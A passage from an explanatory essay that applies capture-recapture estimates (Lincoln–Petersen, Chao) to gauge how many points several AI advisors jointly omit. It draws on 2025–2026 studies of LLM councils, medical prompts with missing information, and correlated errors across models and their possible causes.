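Together, the two advisors mention *a* + *b* − *c* different points. Subtracting this from *N* gives the number that both missed:

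*X* ≈ (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*) / *c*

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. If A mentions 12 points, B mentions 10 and 8 are on both lists, then 4 are only on A's list and 2 are only on B's. Together they have found 14 different points, and the estimate is 4 × 2 / 8 = 1 missed point.

The formula treats the observed shares as if they were exact. It also gives zero whenever one list contains everything on the other, although both advisors could still have missed something. Webster and Kemp instead calculated the average number of missed items across all the possible totals, weighted by how probable each total is given the two lists:

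average *X* = (*a* − *c* + 1)(*b* − *c* + 1) / (*c* − 2)

In the same example, this gives 5 × 3 / 6 = 2.5 missed points. The formula needs more than two shared points and applies when each advisor stops at a number set in advance, as if she had asked A for exactly 12 considerations and B for exactly 10. If each advisor lists everything it can think of, the divisor is *c* instead of *c* − 2, and the average is about 1.9. The standard deviation is 2.9 for the fixed-length lists and about 2.2 for the open-ended ones, so she can't rule out zero missed points, or four or five.

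The estimates are hardly usable when the lists are very short. In the Lisbon table, A and B each mention two of the four points that matter, and one of those points is on both lists. Lincoln–Petersen gives one missed point, which happens to be correct, but Webster and Kemp's formula for open-ended searches gives about four. Long lists are more informative. In one medical review that Webster and Kemp describe, one author found 177 relevant papers and another found 265, including 171 that both found. The estimate was 3.9 missed papers, with a standard deviation of 2.5, out of a total of about 275.

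### Why the estimate is usually too low

Both formulas assume that every item is equally likely to be found, and that whether one searcher finds an item doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it. The first assumption is probably false for advice, since some considerations are much more obvious than others. The table shows the Lincoln–Petersen estimate when two advisors each mention 60 of 100 points, under the four patterns of omission described above.

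| Pattern | Both mention | Both miss | Estimate of what both miss | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent omissions | 36 | 16 | 16 | 60% |
| Half the points easy, half hard | 45 | 25 | 5 | 37.5% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 48 | 28 | 3 | 30% |
| Opposite strengths | 27 | 7 | 40 | 82.5% |

When omissions are independent, the estimate is exactly right. When they are positively dependent, the advisors overlap more in both what they mention and what they miss. The larger overlap in what they mention lowers the formula's estimate of how much is left to find, so the estimate falls from 16 to 3 while the true number rises from 16 to 28. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst when a group of items is much harder to find than the rest, because both searchers can miss most of that group and still seem to have been thorough.

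The estimate is too high if the advisors have opposite strengths, and it can be too high if the lists contain errors. Webster and Kemp assume that both searchers agree that every item counted is relevant. If two of A's 12 points are made up, removing them lowers the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from 1 to 0.5. Failing to recognise that two phrases mean the same thing also raises the estimate, because it makes the overlap look smaller.

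The methods in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) avoid matching but need much more data. They use only the number of defects that each of two inspectors finds in each of many items. If both inspectors tend to find more defects in the same items, those items probably have more defects, and the strength of this pattern can be used to estimate the true average. In simulations with an average of 10 defects per item and inspectors who found 40% and 70% of them, the simpler of the two methods gave estimates with a standard deviation of 2.5 even after 100 items. The methods might help a researcher with hundreds of similar requests for advice, but not a person with one question. They also assume that the inspectors work independently.

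### Three or more advisors

With three or more advisors, the pattern of overlap contains more information. In the 1980s, the statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate that uses only the points that few searchers found. If *t* advisors answer, exactly one of them mentions *f*₁ of the points and exactly two mention *f*₂ of them, the estimated number that nobody mentions is

((*t* − 1) / *t*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

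A point that nearly every advisor mentions is little help in judging how much they all missed. Points that only one or two advisors mention are more useful because they are more like the points nobody mentions. Finding many points that only one advisor mentions, and few that exactly two mention, suggests that a lot remains to be found.

Unlike the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, this one allows some points to be harder than others, provided the advisors are equally able and work separately. If all points are equally hard, the formula gives the right number on average. If they vary, the hardest ones are even more common among the points nobody mentions than among those that one or two advisors mention, so the true number is larger than the formula suggests. The estimate is therefore a lower bound. (The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.)

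In the easy-and-hard example with 100 points, three advisors would produce about 23.4 points mentioned by only one advisor and 21.6 mentioned by exactly two. Chao's estimate is 8.4 missed points, while the true number is 17.2. With five advisors, the estimate is 8.2 and the true number is 8.4. The estimate is much closer because the five have found nearly all the easy points, and those that remain are equally hard.

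The bound holds only on average, so a single estimate can exceed the true number by chance. Invented points can also make the estimate too high, because each will usually appear in only one answer.

But no count of overlaps can reveal points that none of the advisors would ever mention. Ten such points would add nothing to *f*₁ or *f*₂, so for the five advisors the estimate would stay at 8.2 while the true number rose to 18.4. If five answers about Lisbon all make the same points, *f*₁ and the estimate are both zero, whether the answers are complete or all omit the citizenship rule. To tell the difference, she would need a list of considerations from outside the panel.

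## Two measurements of what several models miss together

Two studies from 2026 had such a list, or something close to it. In the first, experts wrote down what a good answer to each question should contain. In the second, a researcher deleted part of each user's message and checked which models noticed. Neither study calculated a panel's detection rate, so the sections below calculate it from the counts each study published.

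### Three models and 3,519 points

In the first study, the LLM council of Wu and colleagues, three models answer a question separately and another model merges their answers. In the September 2026 version, the three were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each answered 100 research questions once, without a search engine.

The questions came from *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that the search company Perplexity built from its users' requests. One question is about the market for structural steel in New Zealand, and another is about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. For each question, experts wrote an average of 39 criteria, most of which describe something the answer should contain, while the rest describe faults. A DeepSeek model scored every criterion from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present). Wu and colleagues counted a point as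 covered if it scored at least 3.

The 100 lists contain 3,519 desired points. The last column of the table shows what we would expect if the three models had the same average coverage but independent omissions.

| Models that covered the point | Points | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 761 |
| Two | 582 | 1,521 |
| One | 419 | 1,012 |
| None | 933 | 225 |

With three models and 3,519 points, there were 10,557 chances to cover a point. The models covered 3 × 1,585 + 2 × 582 + 419 = 6,338, or 60%, so on average each missed about 40% of the points, like advisors A and B in the earlier examples. If their omissions were independent, all three would miss 0.4³, or about 6.4%, of the points, which is 225. In fact, all three missed 933, more than four times as many.

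The detection rate comes from the same counts. The models made 10,557 − 6,338 = 4,219 omissions between them:

- 582 were on points that both other models covered.
- 838 were on points that one other model covered, since two models missed each of those 419 points.
- 2,799 were on points that no model covered.

Comparing the answers could reveal the omissions in the first two groups, which make up 1,420 of the 4,219 omissions, or 34%. If the omissions had been independent, the detection rate would have been 1 − 0.4² = 84%.

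Most of that 34% comes from the first comparison. On average, one other model covered 24% of the points that a given model missed, and adding the third model raised this by only 10 percentage points. With a detection rate of 24% and a miss rate of 40%, the formula for two advisors gives a correlation of about 0.6 between their omissions.

Someone with only the three answers could have tried to estimate how many points were missing. The simple form of Chao's estimate, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), gives 419² / (2 × 582) ≈ 151 points missed by all three, and the version for exactly three advisors gives 101. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* describes the simple form as a lower bound. Both estimates are below the true number, 933, but too far below it to be much use. A person who trusted the higher one would think the panel had found 94% of the points when it had found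 73%.

### What the 34% depends on

These counts rest on one AI judge. Wu and colleagues used a second judge on 30 of the questions, but it didn't score the answers from GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of judge can change the scores substantially. In *DRACO*, three models graded the same research systems, and the best system scored 75.5% with one judge and 50.4% with another, although all three judges ranked it first.

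The cutoff also counts a point that scored 2, "partially present", as an omission, although a partial mention might be enough to make a reader look into it. So some of the 933 points may have appeared in an answer in a weaker form. Wu and colleagues also report counts for a stricter cutoff of 4, which give a detection rate of 31%. Counts for a looser cutoff would be more useful here, because they would show how many points all three models left out completely.

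Many of the points aren't considerations in the sense used here. Going by the averages in *DRACO*, about 57% of the desired points are facts the answer should state correctly, such as the year a stadium opened. Only about 21% concern the breadth and depth of the analysis, the category closest to considerations in advice. The rest concern presentation and citations.

The benchmark's design probably also makes shared omissions more common. Its builders started from requests where users had been unhappy with an earlier answer. They tested each list of criteria on Perplexity's own research system and sent the task back to the expert for revision if the system scored above 90%, which happened with about 45% of the tasks. They also intended the tasks for systems that can search the web. Without search, all three models will miss a figure that appears only in a recent company filing, however differently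 their makers trained them.

Even if none of this mattered, the counts couldn't show why the models missed the same points. Suppose every model always covers the same 1,316 points, never covers another 832, and has a 58% chance of covering each of the remaining 1,371, independently of the other models. On average, this would produce exactly the counts in the table. In this case, the models don't influence each other and the points differ only in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures.

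But the 832 points could be out of reach because they are obscure, because they require a search, or because the three companies trained their models on much the same text. The counts would look the same in each case. Chao's estimate of 101 covers only the points in the group of 1,371 that all three models would miss by chance, and none of the 832.

Difficulty seems to vary by subject. The merged answers averaged 96 out of 100 in law and 49 in finance, and the single models showed a similar gap. We can't tell from these scores whether finance questions are hard for everyone or only for models trained in similar ways.

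### What a merged answer keeps

Someone who reads only a merged answer depends on the synthesizer, the model that reads several advisors' answers and merges or compares them. Wu and colleagues used xAI's Grok 4.6 as the synthesizer in two ways. In the two-stage method, it wrote detailed notes on where the three answers agreed, disagreed or added something, then wrote the final answer from only the question and the notes. In direct merging, it read the three answers and wrote the final one in a single step.

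The table shows how often the final answer covered a point, depending on how many of the three original answers had covered it.

| Models that covered the point | Two-stage merging | Direct merging |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The synthesizer lost about half of the points that only one model raised, even though it was instructed in the first stage to keep useful points of this kind. These are the points a panel is supposed to contribute. A single answer covered 60% of the desired points on average, the three answers together covered 73%, and the two-stage answer covered 66%. A reader who relied on the merged answer would get less than half of what the other two models added.

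Some of these losses may have come from good judgment. On the question about insurance for journalists, the notes advised against naming a "best" insurer without comparing policy wording, and the final answer lost credit for omitting a ranking that the experts' list required. The answer also included a list of past claims to request from insurers, copied almost word for word from the notes, but it lost credit because the judge required the request to be framed differently.

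Another loss on the same question is harder to defend. Gemini and Claude both fully addressed whether a budget of €15,000 would be enough, but the judge gave the merged answer only 1 out of 4 on that point.

Merging can also produce a better answer than any of the originals. On the New Zealand steel question, the final answer combined employment figures from GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude's suggestions for estimating a missing official statistic. It included a warning that the employment figures were estimates. It scored 88.1, while the best single answer scored 81.7.

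The two-stage method kept more of the points that only one model raised, but the notes may not be the reason. It used about three times as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) as direct merging, and its final answers were about 16% longer. Its average score was 1.9 points higher across the 100 questions, but on the 68 questions where xAI's service reported the same model version for both methods, direct merging scored 1.7 points higher. Wu and colleagues chose that subset after the fact and treat the result as exploratory. Even so, it would be unwise to conclude that writing notes first helps.

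The panel also had little advantage over its best member. The two-stage answers averaged 70.98 and Claude Opus 5 alone averaged 70.52, a difference well within the margin of error. Each did better on 49 questions, and they tied on two. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 6 to 8 points lower than the merged answers, so merging clearly helped compared with using either of those alone. *Fusion beats frontier*, OpenRouter's account of its own merging product, reports that panels beat single models on the same benchmark, but total scores like these don't show which points survived the merging.

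Claude's answer can lack useful points from the others even when the total scores are nearly tied. The total combines facts, presentation and penalties for faults, so an answer can gain an important point and lose as much credit elsewhere. A person who wants to know what Claude left out would learn more from comparing the three original answers than from the merged answer's score.

### Four models and half a message

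The second study, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), examines a different omission, the failure to tell a user that their question lacks important information. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI uses to test chatbots, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Afrasyab then gave the shortened conversations to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

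A reply passed if it noted that important information was missing, expressed appropriate uncertainty or included a clarifying question. It failed if it gave a confident answer as though the message were complete. For example, when one shortened message requested a three-month plan to deal with mild postpartum depression, GPT-5.5 wrote a full plan without mentioning that it might lack key information.

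Of the 50 prompts, 26 produced no failures, 8 produced one, 8 produced two, 5 produced three and 3 produced failures from all four models. That makes 8 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 5 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 51 failures in 200 replies, or about 26%. Twelve of these failures were on the three prompts that every model failed. For the other 39, at least one model passed the same prompt, so the detection rate is 39 out of 51, or about 76%.

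This detection rate is much higher than in the council study, but the failures still weren't independent. Claude failed on 5 prompts, GPT-5.5 on 16, Grok on 13 and Gemini on 17. If they had failed independently at those rates, the detection rate would be about 99%, and we would expect all four to fail together on about 0.14 prompts. They actually failed together on three. The 76% is also imprecise because there were so few shared failures. The rate would be 84% if only three models had failed on one of those three prompts, and 69% if all four had failed on one more prompt.

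### How Afrasyab chose the models, judges and prompts

The panel had one model from each of four companies, but nobody selected the models for having different weaknesses. Afrasyab had planned to use Gemini 3.1 Pro but switched to the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash after hitting a limit on free requests. Flash had the most failures of the four. A stronger model might have failed less often, but that wouldn't necessarily have raised the detection rate, since its remaining failures could be the ones it shared with the other three.

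The same four models also acted as judges, so each graded its own replies as well as the others'. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges passed 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall, which explains part of this gap. In the counts above, a reply passed only if more than half the judges approved it, so a two-to-two tie counted as a failure.

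Human experts were stricter than the AI judges. On a sample of 50 replies, the four judges passed between 66% and 84%. Two independent clinicians, who didn't know which model had written each reply, passed 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician also rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges had approved. If this clinician is right, the models failed more often than the judges found, and there may be more prompts on which every model failed.

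The study may also have counted some good replies as failures. Afrasyab checked the 33 different prompts behind the sample and found that 14 could still be answered after the cut. Seven were rewriting or administrative tasks, where a warning about missing medical information makes little sense. If all four models simply do such a task, their replies might be perfectly good, but the study can still record a shared failure. The prompts were also the first 50 in their set, so they may not be typical of the rest.

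The pass mark was also strict in some cases. One message broke off in the middle of a question about whether a single line of cocaine was safe. Gemini 3.5 Flash pointed out that the message seemed incomplete, guessed the rest and answered it. GPT-5.5, as judge, failed this reply because the answer was too definite. But a reader comparing several replies would have learned from Gemini's that part of the message was missing.

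### Why the two detection rates differ

Part of the difference comes from panel size, since Afrasyab used four models and Wu and colleagues used three. The published counts are enough to calculate the average detection rate for every smaller panel made from the same models.

| Panel size | Council study | Medical study |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 24% | 46% |
| Three | 34% | 67% |
| Four | – | 76% |

With three models each, the gap narrows from 42 percentage points to 33. The medical models also failed less often, 26% of the time compared with 40%, and their failures were less correlated, at about 0.4 on average compared with 0.6. For panels of two, the lower correlation accounts for more of the gap than the lower failure rate does.

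The tasks probably explain much of this. A model only had to notice a gap and say so to pass the medical test, which all four models could do and usually did. The gap was often obvious, because 24 of the 33 prompts that Afrasyab checked broke off mid-word. In the council study, a model usually had to supply a particular fact to cover a point, and asking all three models could not produce a fact that none of them had learned.

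A detected omission is also less useful in the medical study than in the council study, where an answer that covered a missing point gave the reader that point. In the medical study, a reply could pass by expressing uncertainty or asking a question, even if it didn't identify what Afrasyab had deleted. A user who saw one cautious reply among three confident ones would know to be careful, but might not know which detail to add.

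Both situations can arise in the Lisbon example. If the woman forgot to mention her green card, the medical study is the closer comparison, because one advisor that asked about her immigration status would be enough to correct the others. The rule about interrupting her residence for citizenship is more like a point in the council study, because some advisor has to know the rule and bring it up. She could improve her chances of hearing about it by using advisors that can search the web, which none of the models in the council study could do.

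## Why separately built models leave out the same things

Suppose five companies' models all advise the woman in Chicago, and none mentions the citizenship rule. The rule may just be hard to think of, in which case even models with nothing in common would tend to miss it together. But the companies also train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods. If that is why they all left out the rule, a model trained differently might mention it.

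Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, but they know much less about why. Most of the measurements come from exam questions, where each answer is either right or wrong.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

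Two models with nothing in common could still choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, and counts only the agreement beyond that. This is a good way to find pairs that are unusually alike. But if every model learned the same misconception from the same text, the baseline would remove the resulting agreement as though it came from a tempting option, even though a panel can't reveal mistakes that all its models share.

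Kim and colleagues also calculated which features of two models went with more agreement on wrong answers.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture (the design of the network) | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both one standard deviation above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, how often models shared mistakes was much more strongly associated with their accuracy than with whether they came from different companies. This association doesn't show that making a model more accurate causes it to share more mistakes. A company's name can also be a poor guide to how separately it built its model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

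Their simulation of a job market comes closer to showing a shared omission. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The researchers then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% would have missed out (0.75²⁰). That baseline may be too low, since some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but adding more models clearly did little for people the first few had passed over.

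### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are right 90% of the time will agree on most questions for that reason alone. The measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

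Observed agreement is the product of the two models' probabilities for the same option, added up over the options in each question and averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 if observed agreement equals chance agreement, and 1 if the models always give the same answer with full confidence.

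Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and are always fully confident. By chance, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.4 × 0.4 × ⅓ ≈ 5%, so they would agree on 41%. If they actually agree on 70%, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions don't seem to explain this, since CAPA was nearly the same at every level of difficulty and only slightly higher for the hardest questions. But like Kim and colleagues' figure for random picking, CAPA doesn't account for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

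Newer models show a similar pattern in a different task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and a judge with openly published weights was only 0.07. So the strongest judges shared many mistakes that the others didn't make, and choosing them from different companies didn't reduce the overlap. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong, which would make the best judges all appear to make the same mistakes.

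*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that one group of models tended to deviate on the same tasks. Across 62 tasks, their deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, or 0.84 after allowing for the difficulty of each task. Claude and Gemini were exceptions, with a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the group. These two also had the smallest deviations, which left less for a correlation to pick up, but it would still be wrong to treat all leading models as copies of one another.

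### Errors in forecasts and estimates

Error correlations in forecasting are also high, but they are less impressive than they look. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already settled. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

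Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The same outcome is therefore subtracted from both models' forecasts. If two people who know nothing about the events separately forecast probabilities near 50%, both errors will be around −0.5 whenever an event happens and around +0.5 whenever it doesn't. Their errors will be strongly correlated even though their forecasts are independent.

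We can work out how large this effect is. Suppose half the events happen. Two forecasters give an average probability of 0.5 + *d*/2 to the events that happen and 0.5 − *d*/2 to those that don't, and their forecasts vary around these averages independently, with variance *s*². The correlation between their errors is then

¼(1 − *d*)² / (¼(1 − *d*)² + *s*²)

The two people who know nothing have a *d* of 0. If their forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.86. More realistically, suppose the averages are 65% and 35%, so *d* is 0.3, and the standard deviation is 0.23. The average squared error is then 0.175, about as good as Spiro's three models, which scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The correlation is still 0.70, even though the forecasters share nothing except the outcomes.

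Most of the reported correlation could therefore come from the way Spiro calculates errors. The models may still have a lot in common, but to find out, we'd need to compare their forecasts separately for the events that happened and those that didn't. Spiro compares the models with people, whose error correlations are usually between 0.1 and 0.3, but this range comes from other research, not the same 568 questions.

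Some answers may also have been in the models' training text. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models answered them confidently and correctly. The correlation was much the same without those questions. This filter misses any question whose answer only one or two of the models had seen.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) handles this problem better. It tested small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities, where errors can also be correlated because every model guesses too low when the true number is very large. The raw correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83. It was still between 0.60 and 0.69 after limiting the effect of extreme questions and removing the overall tendency of errors to vary with the size of the true number. Models from the same family didn't have measurably more similar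 errors than other models. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the shared error, which leaves similar training text and something about the questions as possible causes.

### From a wrong answer to a missing point

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, but it isn't obvious how this applies to advice. On an exam question, two models can be wrong in different ways, and someone who compares their answers will see that they disagree. But if two advisors both leave out the citizenship rule, comparing them won't reveal the omission, whatever each wrote instead. To predict shared omissions, we need to know how often the second model fails when the first one does. Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't give us that rate, since two models could rarely fail together yet always choose the same wrong option when they do.

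*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures something closer to this, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Fifteen leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.46, and a standard statistical model based on that figure predicted that all fifteen would fail on only 0.11% of questions, or about half a question. The gap remained when the panel had just one model from each family. As with the judges, mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these failures, but the result suggests that correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often a whole panel will fail.

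Exams may also make models look more reliable than they would be as advisors. When an exam question is about whether a three-year absence puts a green card at risk, the model doesn't have to think of that risk itself. Chen and colleagues found with their word lists that models are better at judging an item than at listing it without help, so five models could all pass the exam and all leave the risk out of their advice.

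Advice could be less uniform than exam answers for other reasons. Ali traced much of the shared pattern in multiple-choice errors to one model's tendency to choose certain answer letters, and advice has no letters to choose. In a long answer, one model may also happen to include a point that the others leave out. So the exam results are a good reason to expect shared omissions, but we can't use them to predict how many there will be.

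### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 real requests with no single right answer, such as one for a slogan, and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

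The comparison with unrelated requests isn't very informative, since any two descriptions of an iPhone case will be more alike than either is to a poem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and found that their typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. Similarity above 0.8 was still two to three times as common in the original data as among these answers, so some real convergence remains.

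To find omissions, counting ideas is more useful than scoring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had an AI model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, and a pickpocket in 16.4%. Many other ideas appeared in a handful of answers each. Much of this variety came from five models that sometimes offered several metaphors at once. Among answers with only one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%.

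If advice follows the same pattern, several models will often lead with the same few considerations, even though some of the models can produce others. But we don't know whether people would be more varied. Time as a river is an ancient metaphor, and models may repeat it because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but didn't use them as a comparison, because they suspected that AI had written most of them. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, did find that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's were.

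### Reading the same text

Pretraining could lead separately built models to leave out the same point. The simplest explanation is that the models were trained on the same websites and so lack the same facts. Another is that people rarely write the point down. For example, an experienced immigration lawyer may warn every client about something she has never put on a public page.

Models can also leave out a well-documented point because it rarely appears in discussions of the user's topic. Suppose most guides to moving from the United States to Lisbon are by American citizens, who have no green card to lose. The citizenship rule would then appear mainly on immigration websites, and hardly ever next to a discussion of Lisbon rents. A model that learns to predict this text would learn the rule, but also that people discussing a move to Lisbon rarely mention it. Any model trained on those guides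 could therefore omit the rule, whichever company built it.

Shared training text is a plausible cause, but none of the measurements above isolates its effect. The models in these studies differ in their post-training as well as their pretraining, and their makers seldom publish what text they used. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different collections of text and compare what they leave out of their advice.

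Spiro has some indirect evidence that models pick up human biases from text. Before ChatGPT appeared, forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points on average, and so did the three models. Across five subjects, the correlation between human and model bias was 0.87. But five subjects are very few, and the human and model averages come largely from the same questions. If unexpectedly few technology events happened, both averages would be too high even if neither group had influenced the other.

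### Learning to answer in the same way

The evidence about post-training is better because some companies publish a model both before and after it. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions than among base models, which have had only pretraining. They also compared a few models of about the same size: Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute, Llama from Meta, and one from Mistral.

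| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The base models' mistakes were barely more similar than those of independent models would be, which is surprising if overlapping web text is the main cause of shared errors. The instruction-tuned versions' mistakes were much more alike. Goel and colleagues suggest that the companies may have post-trained their models on similar sets of instructions and answers, but they didn't test this.

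Part of the rise may occur because instruction tuning makes models more confident. CAPA uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so it can rise even if the answers they prefer stay the same. Suppose two models favour the same one of four options on every question and are right half the time. If they give that option 40% and each of the others 20%, their CAPA is only about 0.04. If both became fully confident in that choice, it would be 1. Goel and colleagues found that their general result about accuracy still held with a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities, but the comparison in the table uses the version that includes them.

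Kim and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of single models. It found that the code a model wrote was less varied than the code in its training data, especially if the model had further training on human ratings. This suggests that post-training can narrow what a model says, but each model could come to favour different answers. Narrowing would lead to a shared omission only if different companies' training favoured the same answers.

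Human ratings could lead separately built models to leave out the same things if most people prefer the same kind of answer. Companies often train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train the advisor to score well with it. If raters like a warm, tidy answer about rents and schools and find a paragraph on immigration law tiresome, every company that uses such ratings will push its model toward leaving out immigration law. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments on each of many answers and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people disagreed. An advisor trained with a reward model that misses these differences may learn to satisfy an average reader. But Jiang and colleagues tested only how the reward models scored answers, so we don't know how much a model trained on those scores would omit.

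Similar company rules could also lead models to leave out the same things. Most large developers want their models to be careful with medical, legal and personal questions, and they face similar risks if a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Gringras found harmful omissions in all six models, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because models from different companies could be cautious about different points.

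### Learning from other models

A model can also pick up mistakes directly from another model. Developers use existing models to write or label training examples, and the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. Jiang and colleagues mention this as a possible reason models from different companies repeat the same phrases, but say the cause is unclear because the companies don't disclose their training.

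An experiment by Goel and colleagues, run for another purpose, shows that mistakes can spread this way. They trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks with two possible answers each. They also trained the larger models on correct answers, to see how well they could do without the smaller models' mistakes.

The informative questions are those that the small model got wrong but the large model got right when trained on correct answers. When the large model learned from the small one instead, it got 28% of these questions wrong, giving the same wrong answer as the small model because there were only two to choose from. Some of this is noise, since training on a different set of correct answers changed about 10% of the models' answers, and possibly more on close calls. But 28% is much more than 10%, so the large models probably did learn some of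 the small models' mistakes.

The experiment used small models trained on one task at a time. A company that mixes some AI-written examples with a large amount of other material would probably pass on fewer mistakes. The experiment also studied wrong answers rather than omissions. A teacher model that never mentions the citizenship rule might pass on that omission more easily, because someone checking its answers would see nothing wrong.

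### The same question and the same search results

Even models with completely different training can omit the same point if they start from the same information. If the woman asks only "Is this salary enough to live well in Lisbon?", she steers every advisor towards rents. If she forgets to mention the green card, none of them can apply the citizenship rule to her without first asking about her status.

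This is the only cause that a researcher has created on purpose. In Afrasyab's medical study, all four models failed on the same shortened message. Their training can't have caused the gap in the message, because Afrasyab made it, but training may still explain why the models failed to notice it.

Search gives every advisor access to rules it never learned, but if all five search for "moving to Lisbon from Chicago" and read the same three guides, they will be less independent than they seem. We can only guess how often this happens without an experiment that varies the search results while keeping the models the same. The woman can at least check the sources her advisors cite, and if they all cite the same page, she should treat the five answers as closer to one answer.

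### Advice that four models soften

The most direct evidence about advice comes from *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026). Van Nuenen gave 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice to four small, cheap models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, then compared each model's advice with the highest-voted suitable comment from a person.

In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries.

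To measure this across all the posts, van Nuenen counted words and phrases about leaving, such as "break up", and about staying, such as "work through". The leave ratio is the leaving count divided by the total of both counts. The table gives this ratio for all the posts and for 153 posts on which at least 70% of the suitable human comments leaned towards leaving.

| Posts | Top comments | Gemini | DeepSeek | Ministral | GPT-4.1-nano |
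|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Most commenters favoured leaving | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

All four models used less language about leaving than the top comments, even though their makers are in three different countries. On the 891 posts where all four classified the situation as one involving harm, their leave ratio was still only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments, so failing to see the problem doesn't fully explain the gap.

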